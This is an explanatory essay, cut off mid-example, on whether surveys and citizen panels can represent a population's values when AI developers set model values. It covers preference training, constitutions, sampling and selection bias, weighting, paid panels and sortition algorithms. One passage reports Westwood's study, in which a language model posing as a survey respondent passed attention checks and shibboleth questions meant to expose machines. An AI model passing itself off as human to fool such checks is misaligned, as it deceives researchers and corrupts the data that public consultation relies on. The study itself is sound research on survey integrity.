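# Whether surveys and small panels can represent a population's values when AI developers set a model's values

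## How public answers become rules for an AI system

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of it. That training doesn't settle how the program should treat its users, such as whether it should offer an opinion on abortion, how bluntly it should correct a mistake, or when it should refuse a request. The developer decides these matters in further training, mostly on its own judgement. Some developers have also asked members of the public and turned their answers into written rules or training data. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, trained an experimental model on a set of principles written by members of the public. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, surveyed people about how its models should behave. The target population of such a project is the group whose values it is meant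 to describe, for instance all adults in the United States. Its sample is the people who answer, always a far smaller group.

### Preference training and constitutions

In preference training, which engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees a question with two answers from the model and marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores answers by how well it predicts raters would like them. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this arguably the most common approach, and describes its aim as closing the gap between people's true preferences and the learned model of them. Nobody has to write down a value, so if raters tend to prefer polite evasion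 to a frank answer, the model becomes evasive without any document recording that choice.

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or guide a model. In the method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become training data. According to *Justice After Identity* (2026), the method was meant to reduce reliance on human labels for each case. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which Azar (2026) covered for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, explains reasons at length, whereas the previous version listed standalone principles. Claude uses the constitution to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers, and so now does some of the work that human raters do in preference training.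 OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes it mainly for human readers and usually aims no more than three months ahead of how its models already behave.

The public can contribute to a model's values through preference data or a constitution. For preference data, a developer can recruit raters from the target population or ask that population what instructions the raters should follow. For a constitution, it can invite people to propose principles and vote on them. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that neither technique is inherently more democratic. Values are implicit in preference data and explicit in a constitution, but in both cases either philosophers or the affected public could supply them.

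*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles far more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked with Anthropic on the 2023 experiment, gave much the same reason for choosing the method. This advantage probably shrinks as a constitution grows from a list into a long essay, because citizens can vote on a one-line rule about medical advice but would struggle to vote on a chapter of reasoning. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts while writing its 2026 constitution, and its announcement mentions no survey of the public. At OpenAI, any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves it. The public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and consultations that the company calls collective alignment.

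The public could also have a say in more than a model's values. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) identifies decisions that people could make collectively well before and after those values are set, such as whether to build the system for a given use at all, which data go into it, and whether it has passed its tests.

### From a population to a trained model

A developer might want to know how its chatbot should respond when a user asks for its view on a disputed political question. The chatbot could set out the main positions and decline to choose (option A), or name the position it rates as better argued (option B). A project to settle this with public help goes through the following stages.

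1. The developer defines the target population. It might be the adults of one country, the chatbot's users, or everyone whom its answers affect.
2. It draws a sample, or it convenes a panel: a small group, often selected by lottery, that discusses a question and reaches a judgement for a larger population.
3. It asks. The question may offer A and B, invite people to propose rules of their own, or show two finished answers side by side.
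4. It may let the participants deliberate, which means that they read briefing material, question experts and argue with one another before answering. Deliberative polling, which surveys people before and after such a meeting, is one design.
5. It condenses the answers into something that a training procedure can use.
6. It trains the model.
7. It checks whether the model now behaves as the answers require.

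Later stages do not correct errors made in earlier ones, so flawless training on a skewed sample yields a model that reproduces the skew. A good sample does not guarantee a good result either. OpenAI gives several reasons why its own models depart from the Model Spec, including that training cannot cover every situation and that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new circumstances. The company publishes test scenarios to measure these departures, but a separate measurement is needed to show how well the Model Spec reflects the public's values.

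### The simplified model of public values

Suppose 1,000 people answer the question about political views, and 600 choose A. At the fifth stage, the developer writes "the public prefers A" and trains the chatbot on that statement. The statement is true, but it would also be true of a population that split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1, and the chatbot would behave the same way in all three cases.

The summary also omits how much the 400 people who chose B mind the outcome, and whether they are concentrated in one part of the population. Suppose the sample consists of 800 people from a majority group and 200 from a minority, and 580 of the majority and 20 of the minority choose A. The total for A is still 600, but support is 72.5 percent in the majority and 10 percent in the minority. The summary would be the same if both groups had split 60 to 40.

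Condensing the public's answers gives the developer a model of public values, which is a simplified description of what a population values, such as a list of principles, a set of weights or a trained predictor. A reward model is one example, and at first it keeps more information about how strongly raters agreed than a bare sentence does. Under the usual formula, if raters choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If they choose A 99 percent of the time, the gap is about 4.6. But if the developer then trains the chatbot purely for the highest score, it produces A every time in both cases. Developers normally add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

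*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that merging everyone's signals into a single reward model rests on an "illusion of consensus" and risks erasing minority views. It also finds that nearly everyone wants a truthful system, but that people differ over what makes a claim true. Even near-unanimous support for a principle can therefore conceal a dispute about what it requires.

Simplifying the public's answers is not a fault in itself, because it is unavoidable. Anders Kiaer, the Norwegian statistician who proposed representative sampling to his international colleagues in 1895, compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) explains that no sample can fully meet this standard, because it would have to match the population on every characteristic and every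 combination of characteristics at once. Somebody therefore has to choose which differences to keep, and a sensible choice depends on how the results will be used. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A developer that knows 40 percent of people preferred B has a reason to make A a default and let users switch to B. A developer that knows only that "the public prefers A" might just as easily make A a hard rule.

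A description of the public's values can also go out of date. Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical simulation in which each person's values drift with circumstances while an AI assistant pulls them back towards its stored record of their past values. Strong, unchanging alignment to the record slowed people's adaptation, which they call value lock-in. The result follows from the simulation's assumptions, and no one has yet observed it in a real population, but it is a reason to put a date on any statement of what the public wants.

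### Three meanings of "represent"

CIP described the roughly 1,000 Americans it consulted in 2023 as a representative group. "Representative" can mean at least three things: that the group's views are distributed as the population's are, that the group chooses what the population would choose, or that the group has the right to speak for others.

These can differ. In a town of 1,000 adults, for example, 600 might favour A and 400 might favour B. The town would choose A by simple majority.

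| Group | Vote | Resemblance | Decision match | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 residents whom a pollster selects at random | 60 for A, 40 for B | yes | yes | no |
| 10 members of one club | 10 for A | no | yes | no |
| The town's elected council | 4 for A, 5 for B | no | no | yes |
| 10 residents, 6 of them for A at first, who vote after a discussion | 4 for A, 6 for B | at first | no | no |

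The club matches the town's answer by luck and may well not match it on the next question. The panel that discusses the matter is harder to judge because the town might also have moved to B if everyone had heard the same arguments. A project has to state whether "what the population would choose" refers to people as they are or to people after a discussion.

Political theorists drew similar distinctions earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the views that Hanna Pitkin separated in 1967. Descriptive representation depends on how closely representatives resemble the people they represent. Formalistic representation concerns how representatives obtain their position and whether people can sanction them. Substantive representation depends on whether representatives act in the interest of those they represent. Decision match is narrower than substantive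 representation because it compares one choice with another without assessing whether either is good for anybody.

Chasalow and Levy recount a historical case from American farm statistics. From 1862 a farming journal, and soon afterwards the Department of Agriculture, collected crop estimates from volunteers across the country. The volunteers had this role because they could judge a harvest better than their neighbours, not because they were typical of farmers. In the 1920s errors in the estimates led the department to have farmers report only on their own land, and it eventually adopted random sampling. The sample now resembled the farming population, but the volunteers' long relationship with the department ended. Officials used the figures for their own planning, and being in the sample gave farmers no say over what happened to the data.

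The hardest claim to support for a survey is that its respondents have the authority to represent other people. *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation* (Brown, 2006) lists three ways a democracy authorises people to represent others: election, appointment by elected officials, and professional certification. Randomly selected citizen panels have none of these. Random selection gives their members what Brown calls "lay authority", the standing to contribute their experience and insight to a discussion, but no right to act on anyone's behalf. When Brown wrote, even the Danish and Dutch legislatures, which had sponsored such panels, had given them only an advisory role. An AI company can give its sample real power over a product by promising to obey it, but that would not authorise the sample to speak for people who never agreed to the arrangement.

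In ordinary use, people shift without noticing from calling a sample "representative" because it resembles a population to treating it as entitled to speak for that population. Chasalow and Levy show that George Gallup advertised his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s as miniature electorates that restored the voice of the common man, although the polls also served businesses, newspapers and political parties.

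### Whether to ask the public at all

Later writers often return to an argument by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that no current moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth. Even if someone found the true theory, evidence and reason would not persuade everyone to accept it, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building it into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on those who disagree. Gabriel concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

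Gabriel considers three routes to such principles. The first is to find an overlapping consensus, or principles that people already endorse for different reasons, with human rights as the main candidate. The second is to use John Rawls's veil of ignorance and work out what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. The third is to add up individual views, or let people discuss and vote. The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment that requires no respondents, so arguing for fair principles does not by itself justify surveys. Legitimacy is the deciding reason to ask people, because voting and discussion can show that they have actually endorsed a principle. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes the same position, and mentions both representative samples of society and the communities most affected as possible sources.

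Steingrüber and Baum examine the worry that AI systems impose other people's values on their users. In their example, a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. Its owner is subject to other people's values, but is not coerced as long as they can use another assistant or walk to the shop. On this reasoning, the case for public input is strongest where one system has become unavoidable, and a market with many differently trained systems would partly address the worry without any survey.

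A separate argument, usually based on Condorcet's jury theorem, is that the public gives better answers. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. By the same theorem, if each has a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the doubt about moral truth that led people to propose voting, and that it could also be used to justify a panel of experts.

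History supports those who distrust popular opinion. *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, which newspapers received as a portrait of America, included a questionnaire for schoolchildren. According to the table that Chasalow and Levy reproduce, 66 percent of the boys marked as true the statement that the white race was the best on earth. The researchers had left out the answers of Black pupils. Including them would have corrected the sample but might not have changed the majority, and a chatbot trained on the result would then have learned a prejudice from good survey data. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since many past injustices seemed acceptable at the time. But *Justice After Identity* observes that a model built to resist prejudice is open to the complaint that it fails to represent human values, because it rejects attitudes that many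 people hold.

This objection is an argument against letting a majority decide everything. It is much weaker for questions such as tone, or whether a chatbot should volunteer an opinion, where it is hard to say what an expert would know that users do not. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, at least for some uses, and that seems right. Someone must still decide which questions go to the public, who counts as the public and how it votes. Each of those decisions rests on a judgement about fairness that some of the people affected could reasonably reject, and settling it by vote would require another judgement of the same kind.

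## Which population is meant and who ends up in the sample

A developer trying to learn what the public wants must first decide whether "the public" means its own users, one country's adults, everyone affected, or the whole world.

The adults of one country are the easiest population to sample, because statistical offices publish their numbers by age, sex and level of education, and postal services keep lists of addresses. Anthropic and CIP chose American adults for their 2023 experiment, but they also screened participants for familiarity with AI, which narrowed the population.

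For a product's users, the company has an even better list, its own accounts. Users also know things that other people don't. In December 2025 Anthropic interviewed tens of thousands of Claude users, and its *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that about 12 percent of them worried that AI is too restricted. Someone who has never had a request refused is unlikely to make that complaint. But heavy users are an unusual group. In the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that only about 6 percent used AI every day both at work and in private life, and that these people were disproportionately young, male, urban, employed and college-educated.

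A rule that users choose also affects people who never open the program, such as a job applicant whose letter a recruiter's chatbot summarises. If the case for public input is strongest where a system has become unavoidable, as Steingrüber and Baum's reasoning suggests, then these people have a claim to be asked too. But random sampling requires a sampling frame, a list of every member of the population, and no such list exists for "everyone affected by Claude". A developer who wants to represent everyone affected will probably end up surveying the adults of some country and hoping that the two groups are similar.

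### How to count countries

A project that crosses borders also has to decide how much weight to give each country. Suppose a company is again deciding how its chatbot should respond to disputed political questions, this time with three possible rules: decline to choose a position (A), name the better-argued position (B), or name a position only if the user asks a second time (C). The company operates in three invented countries, and in each one its users are split among the rules in the same proportions as the rest of the population.

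| Country | Adults | Users | Favour A | Favour B | Favour C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenia | 700 million | 20 million | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Yarrow | 250 million | 70 million | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Zell | 50 million | 10 million | 10% | 20% | 70% |

The company can now add up the same answers in three ways.

| Weighting | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By adult population | 40.5% | 24% | 35.5% | A |
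| By number of users | 25% | 40% | 35% | B |
| Equally by country | 26.7% | 28.3% | 45% | C |

The answers are the same in every row, and only the weighting differs. Each weighting rests on a reasonable principle. Weighting by population treats people as equals, weighting by users gives the most say to those who live with the rule, and counting countries equally is how the United Nations General Assembly votes. A larger sample would only measure the three totals more precisely, so the company has to choose a weighting by argument, preferably before it sees the results. The company could avoid part of the conflict by setting a different default in each country, but half of Xenia's adults would still have a rule they hadn't chosen from the full list. A population can also shrink without anyone deciding that it should, as when OpenAI's 2025 survey required participants to read English.

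### Random error

Suppose the target population is settled, and a developer draws 1,000 of its members at random and gets an answer from every one. By luck, the sample will still contain a few too many supporters of A or of B. If the population splits evenly, the typical size of this deviation, called the standard error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. About 95 percent of such samples land within two standard errors of the true split. That distance, here about 3 points, is the margin of error.

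The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The margin is also larger for subgroups. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents are under 25, the margin for that group is about 10 points. If 60 of them favour A, the true share among young people could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, a range too wide to establish that they disagree with older people. Anyone testing 50 statements at once should also expect two or three results to fall outside the margin by chance.

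The accuracy of a random sample depends very little on the size of the population, so a sample of 1,000 people is about as accurate for the United States as for a single large city. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred.

### Selection bias

In practice most people ignore an invitation to a survey, and those who accept may hold different views from those who don't. The resulting error is selection bias. Meng, a statistician at Harvard, derived an exact formula for it:

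error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

In this formula, f is the fraction of the population that answered. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's answers differ, and equals 0.5 when they split evenly between two options. The correlation between whether people responded and whether they favour A is ρ. To calculate it, one would score every member of the population 1 for yes or 0 for no on each of those two questions, then correlate the two columns of scores.

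The formula follows from algebra alone and needs no statistical assumptions. The share of respondents who favour A equals the share of the whole population who both responded and favour A, divided by f. Subtracting the true share leaves the covariance of the two columns, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the response column is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term.

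A hamlet of ten adults is enough to check the formula for survey error. Five of the ten favour A. Four people answer the survey and three of them favour A, so the survey result is 75 percent, which is 25 points too high. The share who answered, f, is 0.4, which makes the middle term, √((1−f)/f), 1.22. The standard deviation of opinion, σ, is 0.5, and the correlation between answering and favouring A is 0.41. The product of the correlation, the middle term and σ is 0.25, which equals the error.

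A more realistic survey might have 52,000 respondents from a population of 260 million adults, which makes f 0.0002 and the middle term about 71. If the population splits evenly and ρ is 0.001, the error is 0.001 × 71 × 0.5, or about 3.5 points. A random sample of only about 200 people would typically be just as accurate, and Meng calls this number the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.005, the error is about 18 points and the effective sample size is about 8. Both correlations are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of the Anthropic Public Record or any other survey of views on AI.

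Correlations this small are easier to picture as response rates. At a correlation of 0.001, about 2.14 of every 10,000 supporters of A answer the survey, compared with 1.86 for B, so supporters of A are 15 percent more likely to take part. That difference seems plausible for a survey about AI, since enthusiasts may find the invitation more interesting. At 0.005, the rates are 2.71 and 1.29, so supporters of A are about twice as likely to answer.

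The same translation shows that a larger sample helps little. If supporters of A are 15 percent more willing to respond, they will make up about 53.5 percent of respondents whether the developer surveys 1,000 people or 52,000. Once random error is included, the smaller survey is as accurate as a random sample of about 170 people, and the larger one as accurate as a random sample of about 200. The extra 51,000 answers would therefore add the equivalent of about 30 randomly sampled people. The published margin of error would still fall from about 3 points to less than half a point. Meng calls this a paradox because more data make us surer of a wrong figure.

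Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 for supporters of Donald Trump in a large academic survey of the 2016 American election, conducted online by the polling company YouGov. This suggests that a twofold difference in willingness is less extreme than it looks. He took the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, roughly 1 in 4,000 of those who voted, and compared their answers with the result in each state. For supporters of Hillary Clinton, the correlations centred on zero. The usual 95 percent intervals contained Clinton's true share in only 26 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), which is itself a poor record. Trump's intervals did much worse, barely reaching his true share in three small Democratic contests and missing it in the rest. Meng left the answers unweighted because he wanted to measure the raw sample, and he counted undecided respondents as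 not supporting Trump, so published estimates from the same survey could be considerably better. Still, the same respondents were close to unbiased on support for Clinton and badly off on support for Trump. A developer therefore cannot assume that a sample that gives the right answer about tone will also give the right answer about politics.

Meng could calculate these correlations only because the election supplied the true result. Nobody can estimate ρ from a sample alone, since everyone in the sample responded. No election measures what the whole population thinks about whether a chatbot should name the better-argued position, so the size of the bias in a survey of values usually stays unknown.

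### What happened with vaccination surveys

Vaccination in the United States in 2021 is one of the few other subjects where researchers could compare big surveys with an official count. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues examined three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The official count came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

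| Survey | Respondents | How it reached them | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | texts and emails to randomly selected households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | online panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4 points |

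The official figures were also subject to delays. Even if they were off by 5 percent, the two large surveys would still have overestimated, one by 14 to 20 points and the other by 11 to 17. In April, the estimate from the Facebook survey's roughly 250,000 weekly responses was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The 95 percent intervals of the small Axios–Ipsos survey contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

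The team that ran the Facebook survey had said that its purpose was to compare places, times and groups, and that readers should treat its national estimates with caution. A constant bias would cancel out in such comparisons, but the survey's errors grew from a few points in January to their size in May. The survey also ranked the states poorly at first. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the official ranking, it scored 0.31 in March, improving to 0.78 by May.

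The Household Pulse survey's failure is more instructive because the Census Bureau did choose households at random. But it could choose only from the about 81 percent of households for which it had a phone number or an email address, and the sample then depended on who replied. Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* quotes one of the researchers warning that even random samples can carry a lot of bias "because of who is willing or able to respond".

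### Quotas and weighting

Survey companies have two standard ways to balance a sample, quotas and weighting. A quota is a required number or share of participants with a given trait. If a company needs 130 women over 65, it recruits until it has 130 and turns away any others. With weighting, the company afterwards counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches known population shares.

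Suppose 35 percent of a population have a university degree, but 60 percent of the 1,000 respondents do. The company gives each graduate a weight of 35/60, or 0.58, and everyone else a weight of 65/40, or 1.63. If 70 percent of the graduates in the sample favour A and 50 percent of the others do, the raw result is 62 percent for A and the weighted result is 57 percent.

The weighted figure is correct if the people who answered resemble those who didn't *within each group*. Suppose instead that the 400 respondents without degrees are the ones who enjoy new technology, and that only 40 percent of all people without degrees favour A. The true figure is then 50.5 percent, and weighting has reduced the error from 11.5 points to 6.5. The weighted sample matches the census on education, so a reader has no sign that anything is wrong. A quota for people without degrees would have produced the same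 result, because the recruiter would have filled it with the same technology enthusiasts. Either method removes bias only to the extent that the chosen traits predict both who answers and what they think.

Weighting also increases the random error in this example, to that of an unweighted sample of about 790, because the result depends more on the 400 people with heavier weights. When Meng adds the spread of the weights to his formula, it increases the error unless the weights reduce the correlation enough to compensate. They often do, but he sees no realistic prospect of their reducing it to the level of a random sample in a large population.

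The vaccination surveys show both kinds of failure. The Facebook survey weighted by age, gender, state and other attributes known to Facebook, but not by education or race. Bradley and colleagues report that people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points, and that respondents without degrees were less likely to have had the vaccine. That omission is easy to correct. But the Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than 10 points too high. Its respondents differed from nonrespondents in some other way, which the researchers suggest was possibly political partisanship. Axios–Ipsos weighted by partisanship in 6 of its 11 waves, but its accuracy probably owes more to recruitment, because its sample matched the population's education even before weighting.

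The most useful traits to weight by in a survey of views about AI are probably trust in technology companies, experience with chatbots and perhaps religion. The American census measures none of them. A project can weight to estimates from a better survey instead, but any errors in those estimates will carry over into its own results.

### Paid online panels

Most AI projects that consult the public buy their respondents from an online panel, a standing pool of people who answer surveys for small payments. Panel members don't meet or reach a joint judgement. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, often after seeing an advertisement. In a probability panel, the company draws addresses at random and writes to the people who live there. Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, recruits its American Trends Panel this way. In June 2026 it asked 3,488 members about health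 chatbots, and it describes the results as representing all American adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). If these members were a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points.

Ipsos also recruits by post and lends tablets to people without internet at home. These people made up about 1 percent of respondents to the vaccination survey in 2021. An opt-in panel doesn't include such people, however large it is.

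Payment also leads some respondents to click through as fast as they can instead of giving their own opinion, or to lie about their age and country to qualify. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how the psychologist Leib Litman found social networks where people trade advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. Many of the answers that researchers had thought were automated came from people abroad with little English who wanted the fee.

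Bogus answers distort estimates of rare opinions most. Suppose 5 percent of respondents agree with every statement. Support for a principle will then appear to be 62 percent if it is really 60 percent, and about 7 percent if it is really 2 percent. The first error changes nothing, but because of the second, a developer looking for minority views to protect may find a minority made up mostly of people who clicked carelessly.

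A newer worry is that language models fill in the survey. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested a synthetic respondent, a language model told to answer a survey as a particular person would. The model passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer that catch people who aren't reading. It also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose a machine by asking for something a machine can do and most people can't. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

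His experiment shows that a program can do this, but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and later writers overstate the danger and treat separate risks as one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found chatbots were not yet infiltrating such data. Both research teams include employees of Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, so they have an interest in the answer. But Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who had no part in the second study, called it rigorous and thought the wider problem was organised human fraud, sometimes with the help of language models. Her view seems the better reading at present, but that could change quickly, because a program that fills in surveys costs little to run and can earn money.

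Even a few fake answers can change a survey's result if they all favor the same side. In a poll of 1,000 people that splits 510 to 490, 21 extra votes for the losing side would reverse the result. A pressure group or rival company might have a motive to submit fake answers once it knows that a survey will shape a widely used chatbot.

Honest participants may also ask a chatbot to write their answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) studied this practice in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* and linked it to homogenisation, meaning that the answers become more alike. Most surveys lose detail as a result, but a project that asks people to propose rules for an AI system also becomes circular, because a suggestion taken from ChatGPT partly reflects the values OpenAI had already trained into the model.

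### The Anthropic Public Record and the 81,000 interviews

Anthropic ran two very large studies within a few months of each other, and they differ in almost every respect discussed so far. For one of them, the Public Record, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people from its online panel, which Meng describes as opt-in, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic designed the study as 52 samples, one each for the 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico, with quotas in each for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. The target was about 1,000 people in most places and about 500 in six of the smaller ones. Anthropic then weighted the answers to match census figures for those traits and for state.

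The published national margin of error is 0.6 points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 0.4, and one of roughly 27,000 people would have a margin of 0.6. Most of the difference presumably arises because Anthropic questioned nearly as many people in small states as in large ones. This lets it report on each state, but it then has to weight Californians up and Vermonters down. The panel seems to have run short of people in some states. Alaska had only 232 respondents, and Wyoming's margin of 9.1 points matches a random sample of about 115.

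None of these margins includes selection bias. Anthropic calls the survey nationally representative, but it defines the population as internet users aged 16 and over and weights the responses to match figures for all residents in that age range. An 80-year-old on an online panel therefore represents 80-year-olds who have never been online, whose views on AI could easily differ.

The survey's own findings suggest that bias could enter through people's experience with AI, which the weights don't take into account. Anthropic reports that on most questions AI did not divide Americans strongly by party, region or education. Job losses worried 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans. If such traits hardly predict the answers, neither having too many graduates in the sample nor weighting by education changes the results much. Experience with AI predicts more, since 54 percent of those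 who use AI every day at work worried about job losses, against 70 percent of those who don't use it at all. If the panel contained 10 percentage points too many daily users and correspondingly too few non-users, the national figure would come out 1.6 points too low, which is nearly three times the published margin. Nobody knows whether the panel was skewed in this way. An error of that size could reverse a close vote on a rule, but it would not change the finding that a majority is worried, or that only 15 percent trust AI companies to decide how the technology develops.

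For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. It set no quota, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) notes that the study covers only holders of personal accounts who chose to respond, and that Claude inferred traits such as occupation from what people mentioned. It could infer career stage for only about half of them. Anyone weighting these answers would have to rely on guesses, and weighting cannot add people who have no account.

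The number of countries makes the interviews seem more globally representative than they are. About 23,000 interviews, or 29 percent of the total, came from North America, which has about 5 percent of the world's people. About 2,000, or 2.5 percent, came from sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 percent.

The two studies also recorded different hopes and worries. When Americans in the Public Record chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48 percent included curing diseases. In the interviews, 19 percent wanted to do better and more meaningful work, the most common wish, and 9 percent wanted AI to solve large social problems, including disease. In the Public Record, 64 percent worried about jobs, compared with about 25 percent of North Americans in the interviews.

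The questions differed, so the enthusiasm of Claude's users may explain only part of this gap. The Public Record offered a list of 20 harms and counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried, whereas the interviewer asked an open question and Claude sorted the replies. Even among people who use AI at work every day, 54 percent ticked job losses when they saw it on a list. If Claude's users are similar to them, the form of the question explains most of the gap and the choice of people explains perhaps 10 points of it.

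Anthropic writes that findings from its interviews "help shape how we build Claude". The interviews are useful for discovering what users want and why, because 80,000 conversations will contain nearly every common reason and many rare ones. They are weak evidence of how widely people share a view, even among Claude's users. The Public Record is a much better source for that, despite having fewer respondents.

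### A sample of the world

CIP's Global Dialogues come closer to a deliberate worldwide sample. Roughly a thousand people from several dozen countries take part in each round of this online consultation about AI. They include people from places that an American survey leaves out entirely, and researchers can look for changes between rounds.

A sample of a thousand people is too small, however, to show what Kenyans or Brazilians want, whether CIP allocated places in proportion to population or equally among countries. Proportional allocation would put about 175 respondents in India, about 40 in the United States and one in Portugal, with margins of error of around 7 points for India and 15 for the United States. Equal allocation among 60 countries would give each about 17 respondents and a margin of about 24 points. The margin for the worldwide total would be 3 points under the proportional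 plan and considerably larger under the equal plan, because the responses would have to be weighted by each country's population.

Selection is probably a bigger problem than these margins. An online study can't reach people without internet access, and in poorer countries people who are online tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than their neighbours. Weighting can correct the number of Nigerians in the sample, but it can't supply the views of farmers in Kano if the respondents are programmers in Lagos. The results are most useful where large majorities in very different countries agree, since an error of 10 points would not overturn a majority of 85 percent. When opinion is more evenly divided, the outcome may depend on who was online and on how CIP counts countries, as it did for Xenia, Yarrow and Zell.

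## How small a panel can be and still decide as the population would

A panel is much smaller than a survey sample because its members have to meet and deliberate. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined ten real panels of 20 to 170 members, half of which had 35 members or fewer. A random survey of 35 people would have a margin of error of about 17 points, more than polling companies would accept. The case for small panels is that a panel doesn't have to measure opinion precisely if it chooses the option the population would choose, or one that is nearly as good.

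### Invitations, volunteers and quotas

Sortition means choosing panel members by lottery. Ideally, an organiser would draw names from the whole population and everyone drawn would take part. In practice, the organiser invites several thousand people at random, and a computer program draws the panel from those who volunteer. In Germany, where municipalities keep the population registers, organisers first have to choose the municipalities. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) is about improving that step.

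In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report that, according to practitioners, typically only 2 to 5 percent of people contacted are willing to serve on a panel. At 3 percent, 10,000 letters produce 300 volunteers for perhaps 40 seats. University graduates accept more often, so they are overrepresented among the volunteers. Organisers therefore set quotas, for example between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40. As in surveys, quotas don't remove all of the selection bias.

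Quotas on single traits don't ensure that combinations of traits are represented either. A panel of 40 with quotas of 20 women and 20 people under 40 can meet both even if all the women are 40 or older and all the younger members are men. Quotas on every combination would solve this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of traits, as Ebadian and Micha (2024) point out in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*. Two genders, four age groups, three levels of education, five regions and four ethnic groups make 480 combinations, or twelve for every seat on the panel.

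### How LEXIMIN draws the panel

An allowed panel is any group of the right size from the pool that meets every quota. With 300 volunteers and 40 seats there are about 10^50 possible groups, and finding one that meets all the quotas can be computationally hard. Before 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, used an algorithm now known as LEGACY, which filled the seats one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found an allowed panel, but it did not control each volunteer's chance of being selected.

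LEXIMIN, the replacement algorithm by Flanigan and colleagues, directly controls volunteers' chances of selection. Suppose six people volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Anna and Bea are women with degrees, Cora is a woman without one, Dan is a man with a degree, and Ed and Finn are men without degrees. Five panels meet the quotas: the four that pair Anna or Bea with Ed or Finn, and the one that pairs Cora with Dan.

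1. It starts with a few allowed panels, say Anna–Ed and Cora–Dan, and calculates the fairest lottery over them. Each panel gets a chance of one half, which leaves Bea and Finn with none.
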